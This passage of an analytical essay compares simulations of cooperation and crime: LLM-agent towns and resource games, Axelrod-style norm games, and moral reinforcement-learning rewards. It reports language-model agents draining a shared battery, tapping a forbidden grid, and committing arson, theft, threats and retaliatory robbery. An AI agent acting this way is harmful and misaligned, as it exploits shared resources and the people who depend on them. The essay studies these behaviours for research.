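| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |

The law-abiding agents died because they shared badly, although the rules made survival possible. The average amounts Claude's agents took imply that they emptied the battery. If two agents draw the maximum of five units each, nothing remains for the other two and half the group dies, which is close to what happened.

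The prompt didn't help, because it warns agents not to get stuck in negotiations on the grounds that every turn spent talking uses up power. In fact, an agent loses one unit of power each turn whatever it does. An agreement to take 2.5 units each would have saved every agent.

The worst offenders, the Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, weren't just trying to survive either. In the scarce setting, the whole group is only 10 units short, which the battery can supply, but these agents took another 360 from the grid. Even when they started with more than twice the power they needed, they drew from the grid about 25 times per run.

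In the village of farmers and thieves, stealing yields less as more people do it. But the grid in Emergence World yields 10 units however often agents tap it, and the victims can't guard it or fight back, so the only limit on exploitation is the agents' own restraint. Scarcity weakened that restraint in some models but not in others. A model's maker doesn't reliably predict how it will behave, since two Gemini models were at opposite ends of the range.

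Mohammadi and Yavari also tried giving agents an artificial conscience. After tapping the grid, an agent received a message that it felt strong guilt and an impulse to put things right. In the scarce setting, this reduced taps from 36 to 8.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 31.3 to 6.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B, and all the agents still survived. When agents also remembered their earlier guilt, taps fell to 5.7 and 3.9, respectively.

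Describing the same feelings in the original prompt worked almost as well for Gemini, with 8.5 taps, but much less well for Qwen, with 20.8. Some agents that knew about the guilt in advance planned to tap the grid first and make amends later. When power was plentiful, though, the description in the prompt reduced tapping in both models more than the guilt messages did. The evidence that an artificial conscience works better than a plain instruction is therefore mixed.

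### Altruists and egoists by a shared lake

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues varied the agents' starting attitudes as well as the supply of resources. They presented the study in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems.

Their agents fish in a shared lake. An agent's catch is proportional to its effort and to the number of fish in the lake. After each round of fishing, the remaining stock R grows by

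r × R × (1 − R/K)

where K is the largest stock the lake can hold and r is the growth rate. If a lake has room for 100 fish and 50 are left, it gains 5 fish when r = 0.2, the harsh environment, and 15 when r = 0.6, the rich one. Agents eat a fixed amount each round and starve if their savings run out. They can therefore die from fishing too much, which empties the lake, or from fishing too little.

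Agents can punish each other at a loss to themselves, and they propose and vote on a common fishing rule every round. They don't see the equations, so they must learn the consequences of their actions from experience. Altruistic agents start with beliefs such as wanting to preserve the lake for future generations, and selfish ones with beliefs such as wanting to catch as much as possible while fish are abundant.

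Gupta and colleagues first simulated simple rule-based agents. Altruists lasted longest in the harsh environment. In the rich environment, they did worse than selfish agents because some fished too little and starved. An even mix of the two did best there.

They then tested altruistic, selfish and mixed groups of agents on each of seven language models, running each combination ten times in each environment. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish stock collapsed or any agent starved. In the harsh environment, altruistic groups lasted longer than selfish ones when the agents used the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o). Groups using smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting beliefs. In the rich environment, smaller models often did better when they started out selfish. Mixed groups had no consistent advantage.

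The model mattered more than its starting attitude. In the rich environment, model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time and attitude for 2%. DeepSeek-R1 clearly outlasted all the others there, often reaching the 50-round limit. In the harsh environment, model accounted for 6% and attitude for 2%, but the combination of the two accounted for another 11%. This supports the claim that altruism helped some models more than others when fish were scarce. The evidence for a similar difference in the rich environment is weak.

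Gupta and colleagues also tested three of the models with parts of the design removed, which gives better evidence about voting than the Claude town's long list of laws. Groups that could vote on a rule but couldn't learn from successful neighbours lasted 27.1 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for groups that could only learn from neighbours and 16.2 for groups that could do neither. Copying successful neighbours can spread overfishing, because the agent that overfishes looks the most successful until the fish run out.

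Voting helped some models more than others. With voting alone, GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models averaged 32.3. Groups that started out selfish did particularly well with voting, lasting 38.2 rounds.

### Peaceful agents in mixed company

The mixed groups at the lake all consisted of copies of one model with different beliefs. The fifth town in Emergence World had a mix of different models, and Akkil and colleagues compared how each model behaved there with how it behaved among copies of itself.

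| Model | Crimes per 100 actions, own kind | Crimes per 100 actions, mixed town | Crimes in mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (3 agents) | 5.3 | 4.2 | 219 |
| Grok (3 agents) | 4.6 | 0.4 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini (2 agents) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Claude (2 agents) | 0 | 0.04 | 3 |

The announcement emphasises Claude. It says that Claude's agents adopted intimidation and theft when placed with agents running on other models, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is three acts by one agent, Kade, out of more than 8,000 actions by the two Claude agents.

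Flora, a Gemini agent, had twice burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent, and had burned down the shared library twice. A fire closes a building for four hours, and agents recharge at home, so the fires at Kade's home threatened its survival. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then robbed it twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no crimes and spent part of its time building a brick monument to agents that had died.

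Kade's behaviour looks more like retaliation, as with Patrzyk and Takáč's avengers, than a newly learned tendency to commit crimes. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so a willingness to retaliate would never have shown there. We can therefore learn little about an agent's disposition from a clean record among peaceful neighbours.

Grok's change is much larger and in the opposite direction. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the restraining influence of a law-abiding majority, though elsewhere they describe the majority in the same town as prone to violations. Most of the town's agents did commit few crimes, as two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes.

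But Grok's agents may have become more peaceful without absorbing any norms. In their own town, they answered punches with punches, threats and theft. If, for illustration, each attack has a 90% chance of provoking another, a single punch leads to ten attacks on average, including the first. If calmer neighbours reduce that chance to 10%, the average falls to about 1.1. Agents that are just as ready to start a fight could therefore have very different crime rates in the two towns.

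With only two or three agents per model, roles and luck also affect each model's crime rate. Flora and Anchor both ran on Gemini, but Flora committed 7.8 crimes per 100 actions and Anchor only 0.6, even though Anchor was the one instructed to create conflict. The small drop in Gemini's rate could easily reflect which roles its three agents happened to have.

Crime in the mixed town levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that restraint may have emerged within the group, but Emergence AI gives a simpler explanation, that seven agents had died. One of them, Mira, had committed 102 crimes and cast the deciding vote for its own removal. The survivors tried to create a new member called Lux. Kade and Lovely published a letter welcoming it, but Lux never appeared.

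A clearer test of whether other agents' behaviour leads a Claude agent to crime would place one Claude agent among nine Gemini agents, try it in every role and repeat each version many times. In half of the towns, the software could stop the others from robbing the Claude agent, hitting it or burning its property, while leaving them free to attack each other. If the Claude agent still committed crimes in those towns, retaliation couldn't explain them.

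## What makes cooperation last or collapse, and how far the results carry over to AI

The societies described so far differ in many ways at once, so their outcomes are hard to compare directly. The table lists the most important differences.

| Case | Who can change role | Who pays for protection | What agents know of each other | What spreads behaviour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village of farmers and thieves | everyone | producers | what each role earns | switching to the better-paid role | a steady mix, unless fences or conscience are strong enough to end theft |
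| Grossman and Kim | amoral people only | each producer alone | how many thieves there are | switching by amoral people | some theft always remains |
| Konrad and Skaperdas | everyone | peasants, through guarding or tribute | what each role earns | switching, and war between lords | warring lords outlast self-governing villages |
| Patrzyk and Takáč, with rangers and thugs | nobody within a generation | those who join fights | who is tough and who defected, for up to 50 others | replicator dynamics with mutation | either side can win in small societies, thugs win in large ones |
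| Helbing and colleagues | everyone, by copying | punishers | neighbours' gains | copying better-off neighbours | moralists can win on a grid but lose in a mixed crowd |
| Spronck and Berendsen | nobody, rules are inborn | nobody, protection is impossible | nothing, or past gifts and thefts | survival and births | much theft, little sharing |
| Dai and colleagues | everyone, by submitting | subordinates | the last 30 events they took part in | decisions by a language model | a single ruler |
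| Zhou and colleagues | nobody, dispositions are inborn | those who fight | past conduct and usually dispositions | survival and births | the winner depends on food and communication |
| Emergence World | everyone | hardly any protection exists | who robbed whom | decisions by language models | anything from no crime to extinction |

### Conditions that recur

Honesty usually does better when protection takes few resources. In the village, ending theft was worthwhile only if doing so used less than half of the harvest. In one setting, Helbing and colleagues' moralists disappeared when the parameter for how much payoff they gave up to punish others rose from 0.1 to 0.3. But force that takes few resources can also help aggressors, as it helped the thugs in Patrzyk and Takáč's model.

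Knowing who did what helps only if somebody acts on it. Victims and bystanders in Emergence World knew who the thieves were, but the Gemini town still had 683 crimes. Results also differ between models on how much information is useful. Sasaki and Uchida's enforcers need a complete public record, while Berger and De Silva find that deterrence breaks down when information is rich. One likely reason is that Berger and De Silva's agents give up part of their payoff to check a reputation, whereas Sasaki and Uchida's agents give up nothing to see the record.

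The rangers failed in large societies, but the moralists, whose neighbours never changed, did not. Population size therefore seems to matter less than how many different partners an agent meets. Group size is a separate problem for Konrad and Skaperdas's voluntary groups, where each member contributes less as the group grows.

Scarcity has no consistent effect. Spronck and Berendsen's agents stole more when food was plentiful, but some of Mohammadi and Yavari's language models stole more when power was short. Scarcity can push theft in either direction because it makes stolen goods more valuable but also leaves less to steal. In Gupta and colleagues' simulated lake, altruists did best where fish were scarce and sometimes starved where fish were abundant.

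How an agent behaves and how well it fares can depend as much on the other agents present as on its own disposition. Grok's agents committed far fewer crimes in groups that included other models' agents. Hypocrites, who defected but punished other defectors, helped the moralists to win.

### Axelrod's norms game

A more basic worry is that a result may disappear when the simulation runs for longer, as happened with one of the best-known models of social norms.

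In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Axelrod defined a norm as existing to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and others often punish them when they don't. In his simulation, each of 20 agents gets four chances per generation to defect, for example by cheating in an exam. A defector gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. Before each choice, the agent knows the probability that any given agent will see it defect. This probability is drawn at random between 0 and 1 and applies to each other agent independently. A witness may punish the defector, who then loses 9 points, while the witness loses 2.

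An agent's strategy consists of two numbers. Boldness is how much risk the agent will accept. An agent with a boldness of 2/7 defects only if any given agent has less than about a 29% chance of seeing it. Vengefulness is the probability that the agent punishes a defection it has seen. Agents that do much better than average leave two offspring, those that do much worse leave none, and mutation occasionally changes a strategy.

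Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations. One run ended with a partial norm against defection, two with little boldness and little vengefulness, and two with bold agents who hardly ever punished anyone. He concluded that the norm eventually collapses. At first, vengeful agents make boldness unprofitable. Vengefulness then declines because punishers lose 2 points each time and get nothing back, which is again the second-order free-riding problem. Once vengefulness is low enough, boldness returns.

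Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. In the second version of the game, if an agent sees a defection and lets it go, anyone who notices may punish that agent by 9 points. The norm against defection became established in all five runs.

Metanorms can also enforce bad norms. Axelrod's example is a lynching in Texas in 1930, where a man in the crowd said the fire was a shame and somebody hit him in the mouth with a bottle.

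### A million generations later

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both games and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed that the norm nearly always collapses without metanorms. With metanorms, it was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run.

Hardly any agents defect while the norm holds. Suppose every agent punishes every defection it sees. A defector gains 3 and the others lose 1 each, putting it ahead by 4. If each of the 19 others sees the defection with probability s, punishment takes an average of 171s from the defector and 2s from each of the others, so the defector's lead shrinks by 169s. The defector stays ahead only if s is below 4/169, or about 2.4%.

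A witness to such a well-hidden defection has little reason to punish it. If s is 0.5%, a witness who lets the defector off saves 2 units and loses only 0.81 on average to punishment by the 18 other possible witnesses. Forgiving agents then do better, so vengefulness falls and boldness returns. The same process can also start by chance. When nobody defects, vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's payoff, so it drifts at random and may be low by the time somebody does defect.

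Several small changes to Axelrod's model produced quite different results. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the mutation rate to a tenth of its original value, the norm collapsed sooner and more permanently. It also collapsed quickly when they divided both the fine for not punishing and the punisher's loss from imposing it by ten, which they consider more realistic. In Axelrod's version, an agent can gain at most 3 per round by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. The norm also soon collapsed when the program chose parents by picking two agents at random and copying the more successful one, although this method fits Axelrod's idea of selection just as well.

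Raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 had the opposite effect, and the norm held in almost all runs. With more to gain, agents defect at risks of up to 11/169 (6.5%). Others are then more likely to catch a witness who does nothing, so agents stay vengeful.

All of this relies on Axelrod's assumption that agents punish non-punishers exactly as readily as they punish defectors. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, let the two tendencies evolve separately among 2,000 agents. When every agent could watch all the others, the tendency to punish non-punishers died out, because agents lost nothing by lacking it.

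Sobkowicz also placed agents in networks where each can watch only its neighbours. Only the first witness punishes, so if an agent has N neighbours who each notice and punish with probability v, a fine of P amounts on average to

P × (1 − (1 − v)^N)

With a fine of 20 and a v of 10%, the expected fine for defecting is 8.2 for an agent with five neighbours and 17.6 for one with 20. A gain of 10 would therefore make defecting worthwhile for the first agent but not the second.

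### Checks for a toy result

Galan and Izquierdo recommend running a simulation many times and for long periods, varying its parameters widely, checking it against mathematical analysis, and trying other programs that implement the same idea. Helbing and colleagues did much of this. They varied fines, costs and networks, and ran some simulations for up to ten million iterations. The published crime counts for Emergence World, by contrast, come from one run per town.

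A few runs can make an uncertain outcome look certain. Rangers won 65% of Patrzyk and Takáč's repeated runs with small societies. If each run has that chance of a ranger victory, five runs will all end the same way about one time in eight.

The guide *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out that without mutation, a population stays the same forever once everyone has the same strategy, so the long-run result depends on where it started. The listed rules of the *Market for Protection* program don't include mutation, and Zhou and colleagues' dispositions don't mutate either.

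The long run isn't always the right period to study, though. Galan and Izquierdo consider the objection that real societies change too quickly for the long run to matter. They reply that a generation in the model has no fixed length in real time, and that a short run can show only that metanorms delay a collapse. For software replaced every few months, delaying the collapse may be enough.

### The dispute over the moral label

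A result can pass all these checks and still not be about morality. The village equations could just as well describe crops, insects and thorns instead of producers, predators and fences. An insect can't become a plant the way a thief can become a farmer, but if both populations grow in line with their gains, the same equal-gains condition determines the mix. The share of the loot that thieves lose to their conscience could be the part of a leaf that insects can't digest.

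Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, discusses two forms of this objection. The philosophers D'Arms and Kitcher complain that modellers don't specify what they are explaining. If modellers mean only behaviour that helps others, then bees would count as moral, but if they mean human morality, their models leave out guilt and the special attitudes people have towards wrongdoers. D'Arms adds that if losing returns is enough to keep people fair, the models imply that guilt is unnecessary.

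Alexander, who built many such models, goes further and argues that they can never explain morality. He says that people want wrongdoers to suffer and feel strongly that they should, but a model can represent only agents that act as if they were punishing. The same model would also fit a world of people who feel nothing and follow strategies they recite every morning.

The objection doesn't affect the term "moral-like behaviour", but it does count against anyone who says that a simulation explains why people are moral.

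Volkov replies by choosing a definition of morality and modelling that. He adopts the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions, which psychologists often describe by what triggers them and what they incline a person to do. Unfair treatment, for example, triggers anger, which inclines people to correct the offender. On this view, an agent is moral if it has such a mechanism, even if it doesn't always act on it. Citizens forced by a dictatorship to inform on their neighbours may still be moral if they feel guilty about it.

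Volkov simulated a prisoner's dilemma among 200 agents, some of which could become angry. An angry agent loses payoff when a partner defects. It may then punish the partner, which uses up some payoff but brings satisfaction. Under one set of values, angry agents who defected survived alongside angry agents who cooperated. By Volkov's definition, a population made up entirely of these two kinds is completely moral, even though some of its members defect.

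The reply deals well with the complaint that modellers don't specify what they are explaining, but it is weaker against Alexander's objection. Many plants produce toxins when insects bite them, so they too have a trigger and a response, and the crop example still applies. Volkov expects that a much more detailed model of anger would make such readings implausible. He admits that his own sketch is "woefully bad" as a model of anger and that no simulation can capture how anger feels.

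In the sketch, the pleasure of revenge also seems to count as success. In one of Volkov's settings, a cooperator without anger gets 1 when its partner defects. An angry cooperator who punishes the partner starts from the same 1, loses 1 to distress, gains 2 in satisfaction and loses 0.5 for punishing, ending up with 1.5. If agents compare these totals when they switch type, as the description suggests, anger spreads partly because Volkov gave revenge a high value, whereas in nature enjoying revenge doesn't by itself leave anyone with more descendants.

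### Which assumptions have a counterpart in AI systems

People who deploy AI agents may care more about whether an agent would still behave well if the payoffs changed than about what it feels. The models can help predict this only where their assumptions resemble the agents' real situation.

Results that depend only on the payoffs agents face could carry over to AI, because AI agents can face similar ones. They can compete for computing time, money and customers, and agents from different makers may meet and trade. Safeguards also use up resources, for instance when a second model has to check every payment. An operator who weighs the cost of safeguards against the losses they prevent will often stop short of complete security, as the village did, and may hope that others will pay for any safeguard that protects everyone.

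Selection among AI agents works differently from the replicator dynamics because developers train the agents and choose which to copy. They can choose an agent that earns less but steals nothing. If they look only at earnings, however, an agent that steals unnoticed will spread much as it does in the models. The outcome depends on what developers and customers check, and none of the models in the table includes either group.

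Copying also weakens the results about stability. Galan and Izquierdo call a state stable if it can resist a single mutant, but a software update can change thousands of agents overnight. Such an update could destroy a norm that would survive any single mutant. It could also move a society out of a bad state, such as the one in Grossman and Kim's village, where all the amoral people steal because none of them would gain by stopping alone.

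The findings on reputation carry over to AI only in part. An operator can restart a badly behaved agent under a new name, whereas the feared fighters in Patrzyk and Takáč's model can't change their identities. On the other hand, if many agents run on the same model, one agent's record is some evidence of how the rest will behave. That evidence is limited, since Gemini's agents in the mixed town had very different crime rates.

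Birth and starvation have the weakest counterpart in deployed AI systems. An operator can shut an agent down, but the agent has no children to feed and needn't value its own survival unless its training or instructions give it a reason to. We can therefore learn little about deployed systems from the extinctions in Sugarscape or the fate of Zhou and colleagues' kin-focused families.

### Learning agents with moral rewards

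Reinforcement learning, in which agents try actions and repeat those that bring rewards, is closer to how developers train AI. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) replaced the usual reward, an agent's own payoff, with rewards based on moral theories.

The next table shows what each reward encourages in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. Each pair of numbers gives the agent's reward for cooperating first and for defecting second.

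| Agent | Source of reward | If the partner always cooperates | If the partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | own payoff | 3 or 4 | 0 or 1 |
| Utilitarian | both payoffs added together | 6 or 4 | 4 or 2 |
| Rule-following | a penalty of 5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time | 0 or −5 | 0 or 0 |
| Equality | 1 minus the difference in payoffs divided by their sum | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |
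| Kindness | 5 for cooperating | 5 or 0 | 5 or 0 |

In the 2023 study, which used slightly different payoffs, pairs of agents played 10,000 rounds. Selfish agents learned to defect against everyone. Utilitarian, rule-following and kind agents learned to cooperate with everyone, so selfish partners exploited them every time. Equality agents protected themselves by defecting against selfish partners, but half of their runs against each other ended in mutual defection, and they sometimes exploited other moral agents. With longer training they slowly learned to cooperate fully, so this result also depended on run length.

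Changing the game did more to make selfish agents cooperate than giving them moral partners did. In the Stag Hunt game, an agent earns a higher reward by cooperating with a cooperator than by defecting against one. Selfish agents in this game reached mutual cooperation with utilitarian, rule-following and kind partners in more than 55% of runs.

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) let 16 agents choose their partners. Each agent could see what every other agent had done in its last game. Half the agents were of one type, and the rest included one of each other type. Four of the types were antisocial, such as agents rewarded for aggression.

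Cooperation reached about 70% in populations with a utilitarian or kind majority. Yet these majorities didn't make the selfish agent cooperative. By the second half of training, it cooperated only about 10% of the time among utilitarians, compared with nearly 40% among equality agents.

The agents' rewards may explain this. An equality agent does best by matching its partner, so it is likely to defect against a selfish agent that defects, while kind and utilitarian agents go on cooperating whatever their partner does. Although equality agents had the best influence on a selfish agent, the population with an equality majority cooperated less overall than those with other well-meaning majorities. The 40% figure comes from only one selfish agent in each of 20 runs.

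The rule-following agents learned to seek out defectors, and the most antisocial agents earned high payoffs by exploiting them. The rule forbids defecting against a cooperator, so a rule-follower can't break it with a partner who always defects. With a cooperator, it sometimes breaks the rule by accident, because agents in this study act at random 5% of the time. It defects in about 2.5% of those games and loses an average of 0.125 per game in penalties.

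Moral agents generally earned less in the game than selfish or antisocial ones. They survived because Tennant and colleagues fixed their rewards in advance. If the researchers had instead copied agents according to their game earnings, most of the moral types would probably have declined.

### Moral rewards for language models

These agents were small programs with no knowledge beyond the game. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied similar rewards to Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google language model. It played the prisoner's dilemma against either an opponent that copied the model's last move or another model in training. It received a rule-following reward, a utilitarian one, its own payoff, or that payoff combined with the rule-following penalty.

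The prompt did not mention cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma, and it labelled the two choices "action1" and "action2". These neutral labels reduce the risk that a model will simply repeat material from its training data.

Tennant and colleagues found that models could learn moral strategies in this way. Further training with moral rewards could also make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and some moral strategies carried over to other simple games. However, the models were prompted to choose the action that would achieve the highest possible score, so a model trained with a purely moral reward learns to do something other than what it was prompted to do. Developers may not want to encourage this more widely.

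In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers calculated what a selfish agent and a morally motivated one would do in a prisoner's dilemma where players move in turn, then trained GPT-4o on those answers. Tennant and colleagues have since proposed combining fixed moral rewards with rewards learned from people, in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (2025).

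Language models already differ in how much they cooperate, even without such training. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o remained relatively cooperative in a prisoner's dilemma about environmentally friendly production, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated little, whichever opponent they faced. Newer models have since replaced all four.

A two-player game with two actions is much simpler than a town with laws, gossip and arson. Researchers could measure how much of the moral training carries over to such a town by placing a trained model and a copy without that training in Emergence World and counting the crimes each commits.
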